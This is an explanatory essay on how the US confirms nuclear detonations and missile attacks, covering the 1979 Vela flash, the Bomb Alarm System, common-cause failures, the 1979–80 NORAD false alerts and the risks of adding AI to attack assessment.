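| More than an hour | Sound from the Prince Edward Islands could reach hydrophones at Ascension Island, 6,500 kilometres away |
| Several days | Aircraft set out to look for debris |
| 18 days | A State Department memo records the CIA consultants' view |
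| 1 to 2 months | Farmers send the sheep with iodine-131 to slaughter |
| 8 months | The Ruina panel reports |
| 9 months | The Naval Research Laboratory reports |
| 38 years | Wright and De Geer publish their reanalysis |

A president facing a thirty-minute missile flight could have used only the first item, and in 1979 even that was not available until the satellite's data were read out. Someone who required corroboration from outside the satellite before retaliating would still not have it.

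An attack on the United States would be easier to interpret in one respect than the 1979 flash, which no warning preceded. If infrared satellites and radar had tracked a missile to that spot, and the flash had come at the predicted moment, hardly anyone would have proposed a meteoroid as the cause.

### What today's satellites would add

The Vela fleet's record of 41 confirmed flashes is weaker evidence that the 42nd was real than it seems, because it dates from years when France and China tested in the open air. If the fleet produced one convincing false flash in the twelve years or so that its bhangmeters watched the Earth, that was a small share of the total only because there were so many real ones. If nobody were testing, false flashes might occur at a similar rate, but every double flash detected would be false.

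Today's system is much better protected against false signals. A GPS satellite can see about 38 per cent of the Earth's surface, so with thirty of them, an average of eleven are above the horizon at any point. They are also closer to the Earth, so the same flash would appear roughly 20 to 30 times as bright as it did from Vela 6911. The Ruina panel and its critics disagreed over whether the light came from the Earth or from a few metres away from the satellite. If several GPS satellites recorded such a flash, analysts would know almost at once that it came from the Earth.

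Press complained in his memo that the Air Force's budget plan for 1982 left out money for 12 GPS satellites that were to carry detonation sensors. The government eventually bought far more than 12 of them, so it did learn this lesson of 1979.

Cloud can dim the light for every satellite at once, but the radio pulse passes through it, so it is useful to carry both optical and radio sensors. Several sensors on the same satellite are less of a safeguard than they seem. In the 1990s two government laboratories investigated unexplained optical signals from three kinds of satellite carrying five designs of bhangmeter between them. On satellites with three sensors, two had sometimes responded together. The laboratories fired tiny particles at bhangmeter parts at 7 to 38 kilometres a second and produced flashes with a similar sharp rise, so small impacts probably explain many of these signals. None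 of the published examples looks much like the 1979 double pulse.

### Testing detectors without explosions

China carried out the last confirmed atmospheric nuclear test on 16 October 1980, with a yield of about 700 kilotons. It is not public whether Vela 6911 recorded the test, but a second mismatch between the satellite's two light sensors would have done much to settle whether the 1979 flash was a nuclear explosion. No detector launched since then has recorded a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere.

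Engineers can still test the parts, but Vela 6911 shows how much such tests can miss. Both of the satellite's bhangmeters worked normally in laser checks. Those checks had little bearing on the dispute, however, because a laser pulse has a single peak and lasts about a millisecond, and the dispute is about what the sensors did some 50 milliseconds after they triggered.

Simulations have a similar gap, especially for small bombs at sea level, because there are no low-yield test data to check them against. The first pulse in 1979 rose more slowly than the one in the French test. Computer models can reproduce this with a 2-kiloton bomb inside about 8,000 kilograms of other material, which would be consistent with an explosion on a barge. In another Los Alamos simulation, surrounding a 1-kiloton bomb with 100 tonnes of sea water eliminated the first pulse. If that is right, a crude bomb in the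 flooded hold of a ship might not produce a double flash, and a detector that required one would reject the signal.

The lack of explosions also means that operators can measure false alarms but not missed explosions. Barring secret tests, every alert since 1980 has been false, so they know their false-alarm rate very well. An engineer who tightens the software to reject lightning can see the improvement within days, but might not learn until a real attack that the change also makes the software reject some nuclear explosions.

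## Are separate confirmations independent? The Bomb Alarm System

The dispute over Vela 6911 has lasted so long largely because no second instrument clearly recorded the flash. More sources of evidence would have helped only if whatever caused an error in one was unlikely to cause errors in the rest. A common-cause failure is a single fault or event that makes several supposedly separate sources fail together. In the 1960s the US Air Force ran a network of ground sensors, the Bomb Alarm System, whose designers took great care to avoid such failures. A power cut in 1965 and a plane crash in 1968 show how hard common-cause failures are to avoid.

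### How the alarm worked

The Air Force wanted to know quickly whether nuclear weapons had struck American cities and bases, partly to avoid launching missiles by mistake, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Atomic Bomb Alarm*. The telegraph company Western Union began designing a system for this in 1959.

*Bomb Alarm System* (2022), an article in the technology newsletter Computers Are Bad, describes how Western Union placed three sensors around each target, evenly spaced on a circle with a radius of eleven miles (18 kilometres). From there, all three should have detected an explosion over the target even in poor weather. A sensor needed only two seconds to send its alarm, and the blast wave would take most of a minute to reach it. If a bomb missed the target and landed on one sensor, the other two would be 19 miles away and could still report.

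Each sensor was a white aluminium cylinder, usually on top of a telephone pole. A lens focused light from every direction onto three photocells, and the electronics tested for a double flash. The first pulse had to be about as bright as the sun, rise in less than 30 milliseconds and fall to half its brightness within another 30. A second pulse had to become equally bright within a second and fade within a second.

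Those limits would suit weapons of up to about a megaton. By the approximation that Delmastro and Spriggs quote, a five-megaton weapon reaches its second peak after about 1.8 seconds, and its light then takes several seconds to fade. Early Soviet long-range missiles carried warheads of roughly that size. Either the electronics accepted a wider range of signals than this description suggests, or they might have rejected the flashes from some of the weapons most likely to be used.

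A working sensor sent a constant tone down its line, which produced a green light at the command posts. If the tone stopped, the light turned yellow to show that the sensor had failed or lost contact. When a sensor detected a double flash, it replaced the constant tone with two others in sequence, and the light turned red. In principle, a broken wire could not be mistaken for an explosion or for a working sensor with nothing to report. RLOAD crews would need the second distinction to interpret silence.

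Each sensor sent its signal to a nearby station on a long telegraph loop. Western Union split the country into two regions, each with three control centres, and connected the three sensors around a target to three different centres. The alarm could therefore get through even if an attack destroyed two of the sensors or two of the centres.

The centres checked each station every couple of minutes. If a red message arrived, a computer stopped these checks, sent the alarm to the command posts, and checked the stations again. Any sensor that had newly turned yellow had probably been close enough for the blast to destroy it. Operators could also test the whole chain by firing flash lamps inside a sensor and waiting for the red message.

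### Small Boy, 14 July 1962

Engineers had one chance to try the alarm on a real nuclear explosion, a Nevada test called Small Boy. *Operation DOMINIC II*, the official history of the test series by Ponton, Maag and colleagues, dates the explosion to 11:30 a.m. on 14 July 1962. Computers Are Bad gives 1963, but the earlier date must be right, since the whole series ran from 7 to 17 July 1962.

The bomb had a low yield and stood on a ten-foot tower. Western Union and Air Force headquarters placed detectors at six distances from it, between about 1 and 19 kilometres. The farthest was about as far from the bomb as a sensor in service would be from its target. Computers Are Bad mentions only three sensors, and adds that engineers had made them more sensitive than usual because the bomb was small. The alarm went through Las Vegas into the national network and promptly appeared at the Pentagon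 and the headquarters of NORAD and SAC.

This was a good test of whether a true alarm could cross the country, but a weaker test of the sensors, which were not on their normal settings. A single explosion also could not show how often the system would give false alarms. The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibited a repeat starting the following year.

The main purpose of Small Boy was to study the electromagnetic pulse. In another of its experiments, the Sandia laboratory measured the currents that the pulse drove through buried communication cables. The measurements also mattered for the bomb alarm, whose sensors reported over commercial telephone and telegraph lines. The same explosion that triggered the sensors could damage those lines.

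### Ninety-eight places, Thule and Clear

The system became operational on 1 September 1962, seven weeks after Small Boy, according to *NUDET, Bomb Alarm and B/C Reporting Systems*, a chapter of NORAD's history of the period. The chapter lists sensors at 98 places in the continental United States and at the Thule and Clear warning radars. Computers Are Bad gives 99 locations. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force gives about 100 and a starting date of 1961, but also says Western Union completed the network in 1962. NORAD's figures deserve the most weight because NORAD used the system and recorded them at the time.

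The museum also lists a warning radar in Britain. NORAD wanted sensors there once the Fylingdales site opened in 1963, but recommended waiting until someone had looked for a way to reduce the high cost of leasing the circuits. The sensors may have been installed later, or the museum may have listed sensors that were only planned.

At the same time, the Air Force was developing a second automatic system, 477L. The Department of Defense ordered it in early 1960, and in February 1962 General Electric won the contract for a prototype covering Washington. The prototype was to have seismic, optical and electromagnetic sensors at four sites, in Pennsylvania, Virginia, Maryland and West Virginia. All were close enough for seismic waves from an explosion in Washington to reach them within about a minute.

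Every bomb alarm sensor measured light, so something that imitated a double flash could set off all three around a target, although their reports went to three separate centres. 477L would also have looked for ground shock and a radio pulse, which would have been missing after a false flash. But all its data would have gone through one processing centre in Pennsylvania, where a fault could have affected every kind of evidence.

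The Air Force planned to have the prototype partly working by April 1963 and complete by the end of that year. A second phase was to cover target areas across the United States and Canada, confirming explosions and supplying data on fallout and damage. Officials sent the second-phase plan back for further study, with instructions to consider less ambitious options, the cost, and what the bomb alarm could already do. That study was still under way when NORAD's historians wrote their account.

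### Two red lights in a blackout

During the north-eastern blackout of 9 November 1965, every bomb alarm in the affected area should have turned yellow. Two alarms in different cities turned red instead because of circuit errors, according to Phillips. The command centre of the Office of Emergency Planning, a civilian agency, went on full alert.

The civilian staff had some reason for alarm. A nuclear attack on two cities could well have caused a regional power cut, and the control computers treated new yellow lights after a red one as a likely sign of blast damage. The red lights and the blackout therefore seemed to confirm each other, but the power failure had caused the red lights.

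The blackout probably also removed the best check on the false signals. An explosion over a city should turn all three of its sensors red. If only one sensor in each city had turned red, green lights from the other two would have shown that it was malfunctioning. With the power off, the other two were probably yellow, which gave the staff no evidence for or against an explosion.

It is puzzling that a power cut could turn on a red light, since that required two particular tones from the sensor and then a coded message from the station. The museum says the alarm was not sensitive to lightning, sunlight or electrical surges. That may be true of the photocells, and Western Union had made it very hard for the wrong kind of light to cause an alarm. But the false alarms had another cause, and a fault in the circuits behind the photocells, or in the equipment that lit the lamps, could bypass the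 photocells.

Phillips does not explain why the military stayed calm. Its officers could consult the warning radars at Thule, Clear and Fylingdales, which presumably showed no missiles and did not depend on the power supply in New York or Boston. A civilian command centre probably had less information. If so, the radars were a more useful check than any number of extra bomb alarms on the same power grid would have been.

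### The bomber at Thule

The sources involved in the January 1968 crash looked much more varied. NORAD could learn whether an attack had destroyed Thule through a direct radio link, the bomb alarm, or the radio of the B-52 that circled nearby to check on the base.

On 21 January a fire broke out aboard that bomber. The pilot prepared for an emergency landing at Thule, but the fire spread and the crew had to bale out before anyone could tell SAC. The empty aircraft flew over the base and crashed on the sea ice seven miles offshore. Its fuel and the conventional explosives in its hydrogen bombs blew up, but there was no nuclear explosion.

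Sagan's *The Limits of Safety*, on which Phillips relies, considers what NORAD would have seen if there had been a nuclear explosion. At the time, nobody could guarantee that the bombs were "one-point safe", meaning that an accidental detonation at one point in the conventional explosives would not set off a nuclear explosion. If one had exploded, the bomb alarm would have turned red and both radio links would have gone dead. All three would have indicated a successful attack on the base and the bomber, a combination officers would hardly have expected from an accident.

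An accidental nuclear explosion, however, might have been much smaller than the bomb's full yield. A small explosion seven miles away could have triggered the alarm without silencing the base, and a single call from Thule, by radio or submarine cable, would then have shown that the base had survived. The argument is stronger for a large explosion, or for a crash much closer to the base, which the burning aircraft had just flown over.

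The bomb alarm may also have been out of service by then. The museum says the system operated until 1967, but Phillips includes the alarm among the links that existed in January 1968. The sensors at Thule may have stayed in service longer than most, or one of the dates may be wrong. Without the alarm, NORAD would have had two dead radio links and no positive report of an explosion, evidence about as weak as the dead lines SAC faced in November 1961.

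Officers would have had other evidence. The Thule radar should have tracked incoming missiles before it went silent, so a missile strike with no track would have looked odd. But officers might still have suspected sabotage or a weapon flying too low for the radar.

To reach the right explanation, someone would have had to remember the bomber. SAC had sent it and knew it was there. The White House may not have known, because the map of airborne alert routes that the president had approved showed no flight near Thule, and the Air Force had apparently changed the route without telling him or his staff. The president's advisers could therefore have counted three separate confirmations without knowing that one aircraft could have caused them all.

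That aircraft was an extra safeguard, but its bombs created a new way for an accident to look like an attack. After the crash, the Air Force removed this danger by continuing the Thule watch without nuclear weapons.

Wentworth, a contributor to a website on Cold War communications, repeats a story from a late friend who worked in Thule's submarine cable building. According to the friend, the bomber struck the bomb alarm's cable, the alarm wrongly reported a nuclear explosion, and SAC raised its alert until communications returned. Phillips mentions no such signal. The friend also placed the crash close to the cable building, but the aircraft came down seven miles away. On Western Union's design, a cut cable should have produced yellow. The story is still possible, because the 1965 errors show that a damaged circuit could produce red, but it is second-hand and unverified.

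### What a shared cause does to the odds

Suppose that two alarms each give a false signal once in a thousand trials. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong in the same trial is:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

That is one in a million. Now suppose that once in ten thousand trials a shared cause, such as a power failure, trips both of them. Each alarm is still wrong once in a thousand trials, so anyone who tested the alarms one at a time would notice no difference. But the chance that both are wrong together becomes:

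0.0001 + (0.0009 × 0.0009) = 0.0001, or about one in ten thousand

False agreement is now about a hundred times likelier, although only a tenth of each alarm's false signals have the shared cause.

The effect on what an officer should believe is just as large. Suppose the officer puts the chance of a nuclear explosion at one in 100,000 before looking at the alarms, and the alarms never miss a real explosion. The table shows the chance that an explosion has occurred if all the alarms report one.

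| Share of each alarm's false signals with a common cause | Two alarms are wrong together | Chance the explosion is real if two agree | Three alarms are wrong together | Chance the explosion is real if three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in a million | 91% | 1 in a billion | 99.99% |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 48% | 1 in 100,000 | 50% |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 9% | 1 in 10,000 | 9% |

A third alarm adds little if the event that tripped the first two would trip it too, as with the fourth sensor under a voting rule. If a tenth of the false signals had a common cause, the chance of an attack after three red lights would be only one in eleven, but an officer who assumed the alarms were independent would be almost certain of an attack.

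The shared cause is also hard to measure. To estimate the probability of an event that happens once in ten thousand trials, engineers would need tens of thousands of trials under realistic conditions, including blackouts, storms and crashes. The bomb alarm operated for only about five years. Engineers could use its flash lamps to test whether a sensor detected light and whether the alarm got through, but not how two circuits in different cities would behave when the grid failed.

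### Whether more safeguards make a system safer

Sagan later extended his argument to security guards. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials and experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites, and Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could make the sites less secure. Donald Norman, a design specialist, endorsed the article in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) and argued that many attempts to improve safety weaken the system they are meant to protect.

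Sagan gave three reasons why adding safeguards may not make a system safer. A new safeguard can introduce a fault that defeats the other safeguards, as an armed bomber might have done at Thule. People may also check less carefully because they expect somebody else to catch a mistake. And an organisation that feels safer may take bigger risks. In attack assessment, an operator might pass on a doubtful signal, believing the next office will reject it, or a government might keep its missiles closer to launch because it trusts its alarms.

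*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested these ideas by simulating a simple security system and adding guards to it. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that extra protection may backfire under certain assumptions, but not how often it does in real organisations.

Others thought the warning went too far. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, suggested more ways extra guards could cause trouble, but pointed out that such arguments are only reasons to think the problem through, not evidence that more guards would bring no substantial benefit. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, objected that an earlier article, presumably Sagan's, overemphasized the pitfalls.

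The arithmetic largely supports the defenders. A single alarm is wrong once in 1,000 trials, while two alarms that must agree are wrong together about once in 10,000, even with the shared cause. The second alarm still cuts false reports by a factor of ten, which is well worth having, though independent alarms would cut them by a factor of a thousand.

Redundancy also protects against missed explosions. Suppose that each of the three sensors around a city is out of service 10 per cent of the time, and that a tenth of those outages affect all three at once. The chance of having no working sensor is:

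0.01 + (0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09) = 0.011

Three sensors would cover a city much more reliably than one, even though some outages would not be independent. A city would have no cover 10 per cent of the time with one sensor and about 1 per cent of the time with three. If all the outages were independent, the figure for three would be 0.1 per cent.

Yellman also separates two kinds of related failure, a distinction that helps in choosing a remedy. In a cascading failure, one component's failure causes others to fail. In the imagined explosion at Thule, for example, the loss of the bomber would have silenced the base and triggered the alarm. The remedy is to remove whatever makes that component dangerous to the others, in this case its bombs. In the other kind, an outside event affects several components at once, as the 1965 blackout did. Backup batteries or a separate power supply might have helped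 in the blackout, but removing a sensor would not have.

Sagan's argument is a very good reason not to multiply small probabilities together until a false alarm looks impossible, though it is a poor reason to rely on a single sensor. Before adding another source, designers need to ask what it shares with the existing ones, such as power, cables, buildings, software and maintenance staff. Western Union's three separate loops removed only some of these shared dependencies. Even the loops may have been less separate than they looked on a diagram, since the circuits that failed in 1961 had also looked separate.

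By the late 1960s, satellites and better communications had made the Bomb Alarm System unnecessary. A power cut in New York cannot trip a sensor on a GPS satellite, and an enemy cannot destroy the sensor by bombing the city it monitors. But the satellites' reports still pass through the ground stations and ICADS, where a single fault could affect them all.

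## Do computers that combine the evidence reduce error?

A report from a working sensor can still go wrong on its way to a commander. On 9 November 1979 and in June 1980, American officers' screens showed large Soviet missile attacks when satellites and radars had detected none. The errors arose in NORAD's computers and in the equipment that sent the computers' output to other command posts.

### Why computers do the combining

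Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated the alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, explains why the military needs computers to combine the evidence. Infrared satellites had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, the report found, so the satellites also picked up many harmless events. From January 1979 to June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences about such events or about changes to the sensors, nearly seven a day. They held another 147 about possible threats to North America.

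Few of these conferences had to finish by a deadline, but in a real attack officers might have only minutes to match hundreds of satellite detections with radar tracks. Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, quotes a defence-industry manager who thought people could no longer merge so much data by hand. Borning, a computer scientist, accepted this reason for automating the work but thought automation left people less and less time to check the results.

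By 1981 NORAD's system had 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). One segment processed missile warnings, nuclear detonation reports and aircraft tracks, so a single fault there could have affected both kinds of evidence that RLOAD depends on.

### The simulated attack of 9 November 1979

The November alarm began when data from a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display. The system automatically sent the same picture to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command (SAC). The screens showed about 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive.

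*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) gave Brzezinski Defense Secretary Brown's detailed explanation of the incident to pass on to the president. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that something was wrong. The display included more than 200 incoming submarine missiles, but the radars had detected none and the satellites showed no launches, though both systems were working. A threat assessment conference, the middle of three levels of emergency call, judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes for NORAD's own formal assessment.

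Meanwhile, NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Brown assured Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated.

Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because staff were testing the computers with attack software that "inexplicably" reached the live display. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force chief of staff that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

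Brown nevertheless told Carter that a ban on connecting the test computer without warning had "eliminated" the possibility of a repeat. On 5 March 1980, a related error occurred during a test of a new radar not yet in service. The system mistook a simulated target for a real one, and NORAD called a conference to evaluate it, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980).

### The faulty chip of June 1980

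NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In late May a small computer that prepared the messages began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random.

At 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, SAC's screens showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later, more. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's memo to Carter, gives the sequence. The count jumped to 200, and within two minutes SAC ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. After six minutes, SAC's screens showed 2,020 missiles. After twelve minutes, the Pentagon's screens showed 200, and soon afterwards indicated that 220 land-based missiles had already landed.

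That last display should have been easy to reject, since 220 nuclear explosions on American soil would have been obvious. Yet neither Brown nor Hart and Goldwater mention detonation sensors among the checks that officers used.

According to Brown's timeline, the threat assessment conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display. Borning gives just over three minutes for the alert, but Brown's timeline is probably more reliable because it was written within days. The Pentagon duty officer had called the conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, according to Hart and Goldwater. But the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off because its procedures called for this during such a conference.

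NORAD then kept the system in the same configuration, hoping the error would recur and reveal its source. It recurred on 6 June, and SAC's crews started their engines again. A software change meant to catch the fault had failed.

| Date | What the screens showed | What officers did | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | About 1,400 missiles | Launched fighters and the president's airborne command post | Simulated attack data on the live display |
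| 28 May 1980 | 2,020 missiles at SAC for six seconds | Took no alert action | The computer that prepared NORAD's messages |
| 3 June 1980 | Two missiles, then 200, then 2,020 at SAC | Started bomber engines and launched a Pacific command aircraft | The same computer |
| 6 June 1980 | 2,000 missiles at SAC | Started bomber engines | The same computer |

Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip. Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests, although Ford Aerospace engineers still concluded that it was the cause.

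The story of Brzezinski's telephone calls may also date from June 1980. The National Security Archive takes it from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who heard it from Brzezinski. In Gates's account, Odom called at 3 a.m. to report 250 missiles and then 2,200. The time and numbers are closer to those of the 3 June alarm than to those of the November one. Odom had received another night-time call on 3 October 1979, about a supposed submarine missile off Oregon, according to the Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The radar had actually detected a falling rocket body. Gates or Brzezinski could easily have merged these events.

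### How officers recognised the errors

Hart and Goldwater report that within minutes on 3 June every command post had concluded that the data were wrong. The officers had three reasons:

- The sensors showed no missiles.
- The numbers changed in ways that made no sense for an attack.
- Different command posts had different numbers on their screens.

SAC and the Pentagon could check the sensors because the infrared satellites and the newest submarine-warning radars sent data straight to them as well as to NORAD. The older radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain reported only through NORAD, so SAC had to rely on a telephone call for those.

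NORAD's screen received its data by another route and never showed the false missiles. This helped NORAD's officers reject the alarm, but it also kept them from seeing what their computer was sending to everyone else.

Human judgement worked well here, but under favourable conditions. There was no crisis, the satellites were working, and the random twos did not look much like a Soviet attack. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" once officers knew that the data were wrong, and they wondered whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real warning.

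### An error that dual phenomenology cannot catch

On the rough figures used earlier for satellites and radars, false alarms from two independent sensors should overlap only about once in 500 years. But NORAD officials told Hart and Goldwater that computers or communications equipment might send false information two or three times a year, over a thousand times as often. The officials' figure is an estimate, because nobody had kept records before June 1980, and most of these errors would have been easy to dismiss.

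Computer errors that looked like attacks, however, caused serious alarm. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers called four threat assessment conferences. Two followed the computer errors of 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980, one followed the October radar error, and one followed a real Soviet training launch. At two or three faults a year, computers and communications would have produced three to five in that time, so perhaps half of their errors led to a threat assessment conference. Only about one in 70 conferences on possible threats escalated that far. A wrong digit can add two thousand missiles to an apparent attack, far more than the single missile usually added when a sensor misreads a rocket body.

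Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree does not protect against an error introduced after the computers have compared their readings, so the officers need a way to see the sensors' own data.

### What the military changed

Most of the repairs compared NORAD's messages with some other source:

- NORAD stopped using blank attack warnings to test its lines. If a message containing missile numbers now went out, an alarm would sound in its own command post.
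- Engineers added error-detecting codes, which reveal whether a message has changed on the way. Borning was surprised that such important data had lacked them.
- A new screen showed NORAD's officers what they were sending, and the commander had to release outgoing warnings.
- SAC's duty officers had been under orders to alert the bombers on any sign of attack. Under most conditions they would now compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds first.
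- The command posts kept voice lines open so that they could identify a false display quickly.

The Air Force also spent $16 million on a separate test centre, so engineers no longer had to test software on the live system. GAO, the audit office, thought this should prevent another alarm like the one in November 1979.

These were good repairs, but GAO testified in 1985 that false events had continued and that NORAD's computers still processed data differently from those at other commands. Such differences can cause confusion, but they may also help expose a fault. In June 1980, the mismatched screens were one of the clues. As a stopgap, Brown had switched NORAD to a backup computer that gave every command post the same information, so an error in that computer would have looked the same everywhere.

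Officials disagreed about how dangerous the alarms had been. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war. GAO's 1985 testimony described American forces as having come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both descriptions are reasonable. Nobody came close to launching a missile, but SAC twice started its bombers' engines because of a bad chip. Soviet officers might have seen those preparations and made their own. Pentagon officials found no sign that this had happened, but could not rule out that a future alarm would set off such a chain reaction.

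Hart and Goldwater also recommended keeping the people who assess an attack separate from those who respond to it, because the two jobs involve different considerations at a moment of great pressure. The United States has only partly followed this advice, since STRATCOM, which commands the nuclear forces, also assesses some attacks.

### Why better parts may not be enough

Borning thought that engineers could make NORAD's computers much more reliable, but that they could never list every situation the computers might face. In 1960, the rising moon set off the Thule radar, and the system indicated an attack with 99.9 per cent certainty because its designers had not thought of the moon when they wrote its specification. A mathematical proof that the software met that specification would not have prevented the alarm. Methods of checking software have improved greatly since 1987, but they still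 cannot reveal an event that the designers left out of the specification.

Repairs and backups can add errors too. Borning cites an estimate that a software correction has a 20 to 50 per cent chance of introducing a new fault. The first space shuttle carried four main computers running the same software, and a fix for an earlier timing error created a 1-in-67 chance that they would start out of sync. They did, and NASA delayed the launch.

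Borning was equally wary of calculations that made an accidental launch look impossible. Richard Garwin had proposed firing about 50 Minuteman missiles on evidence from infrared satellites alone if American submarines became vulnerable. Garwin calculated that even if the missiles received a thousand random signals a minute, the risk that one would match the launch code would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. Borning accepted the arithmetic but thought it misleading, because a launch code is much more likely to be sent by mistake than to appear by chance.

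Leveson (2019), a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* that a system can fail even when every part works. Leveson's example is the Mars Polar Lander, whose legs produced a normal signal as they unfolded. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still above the surface.

In 2005 engineers used Leveson's methods to look for similar problems in the US missile-defence system. Leveson describes some of their findings in a fictional version of the system. During tests, a firing command meant for a simulator could, for a brief interval, reach a live launcher. In another case, the commands to enable and disable firing travelled by different channels and could arrive in the wrong order. Testing each part alone would probably not have revealed either problem.

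The November 1979 alarm seems closer to this kind of failure than the June 1980 alarm. As far as anyone could establish, the display correctly showed the attack data it received, but the data should never have reached it. A second display computer receiving the same data would have shown the same attack.

Leveson recommends simplifying nuclear command systems, using as little software as possible and keeping AI out of them, because engineers cannot establish that it is trustworthy. She credits past safety to conservative engineering that avoided software in critical functions. That is true of the mechanical devices that prevent accidental detonation, but NORAD already depended on millions of software instructions in 1980. The officers' separate access to the sensors did more to protect the United States from those alarms than any lack of software.

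### What STRATCOM wants from AI

At an intelligence conference in Tampa in August 2026, STRATCOM's commander, Admiral Richard Correll, described what he wanted from AI (Breaking Defense, *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says*, 2026; GovCIO Media, *Stratcom Commander*). According to GovCIO Media, Correll expects AI to flag signs of change long before an analyst could, giving leaders more warning. He also wants to combine data from space-based sensors with other intelligence to detect threats better, and to use AI for decision support and war games. He said that AI would not replace people in key decisions.

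These are mostly aims, and Correll said the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in using new technology. Salem's *STRATCOM* reports that at the command's deterrence symposium he listed integrating AI alongside modernising nuclear command and control. Neither account identifies an AI system that now decides whether a missile warning or a detonation report is real.

An AI that only sorts intelligence can still affect that judgement. Suppose an officer puts the chance of an attack at 1 per cent, then receives a sensor report that is 100 times as likely in a real attack as in a false alarm. The officer should raise the estimate to about 50 per cent. If an AI tool had already misread troop movements and raised the starting estimate to 10 per cent, the same report would raise it to about 92 per cent. The tool would have no part in the launch decision, but the officer would be far more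 likely to advise the president that the attack was real.

### What the rules on human control cover

The main public commitments concern the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of that decision. The next month Congress passed a defence act stating that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications.

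These commitments, like the US policy of reserving the launch decision for humans, would still let a government use software to decide which signals a commander sees. A rule for assessment would have to cover other things, such as whether officers can see the original sensor data and have time to look at it.

Testing is another gap. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, examines a 2020 STRATCOM instruction on testing nuclear weapon systems. The instruction rates the radio links between airborne command posts and missile silos as fully satisfactory at 99 per cent connectivity and unacceptable below 96 per cent. Hayes argues that AI would need different measures and finds it unclear how STRATCOM would assess the reliability of AI. General John Hyten, an earlier STRATCOM commander, told Congress in 2019 that he had never lost contact with the nuclear forces but could not really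 explain why the system worked so well. Adding AI would probably make the system harder to explain.

### Whether people correct the machine

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a computer's advice when they should question it. Some people make the opposite mistake and reject good advice because it came from a computer.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for both distrust of AI and over-reliance on it. The participants had to identify aircraft, and some received advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The results also depended on how hard the task was and on whether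 the adviser was described as highly competent or still in testing.

This suggests that a short training course could make officers trust an AI system more without making them better at spotting its mistakes. But the participants were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task with nothing at stake. Warning officers are trained specialists who see false signals every day, so the experiment cannot show how often they would accept a false attack warning.

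The events of 1980 provide a little evidence from real officers. On 6 June, three days after a false alarm from the same computer, SAC again sent its crews to their bombers. The duty officers may have doubted the warning, but their orders were to alert the bombers on any sign of attack, and Brown explained that SAC did so even when it knew the data were ambiguous. Procedures in a warning centre can therefore make people act on a machine's output whether or not they believe it.

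The officers' access to other evidence probably matters more than their attitude to computers. Suppose a combined display shows one convincing false attack a year. If officers who can check the sensors directly reject 999 out of 1,000 of these false attacks, they will accept one as real about once in 1,000 years. If officers who see only the combined display reject nine out of ten, they will accept one about every ten years. These rates are invented, but they show how much protection a government could lose even if it keeps a person in the same post with the same authority.

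### The shortage of real attacks to learn from

Many AI systems learn to classify events from labelled examples. Satellites have detected many test launches, space launches and missiles fired in regional wars, so a program can learn to recognise a rocket. But nobody has recorded a large nuclear missile attack, and no sensor has recorded an atmospheric nuclear explosion since 1980, barring secret tests.

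Suppose that engineers tested a new detonation classifier on the 41 confirmed flashes that the Vela satellites recorded before September 1979, and that it recognised every one. By a standard rule of statistics, if a test produces no failures in n trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence:

3 / 41 = 0.07

The classifier could therefore miss about 7 per cent of real explosions. To show that it missed fewer than one in a thousand, engineers would need to test it on about 3,000 recorded explosions without a miss. Even then, the result would apply only to explosions like those in the test.

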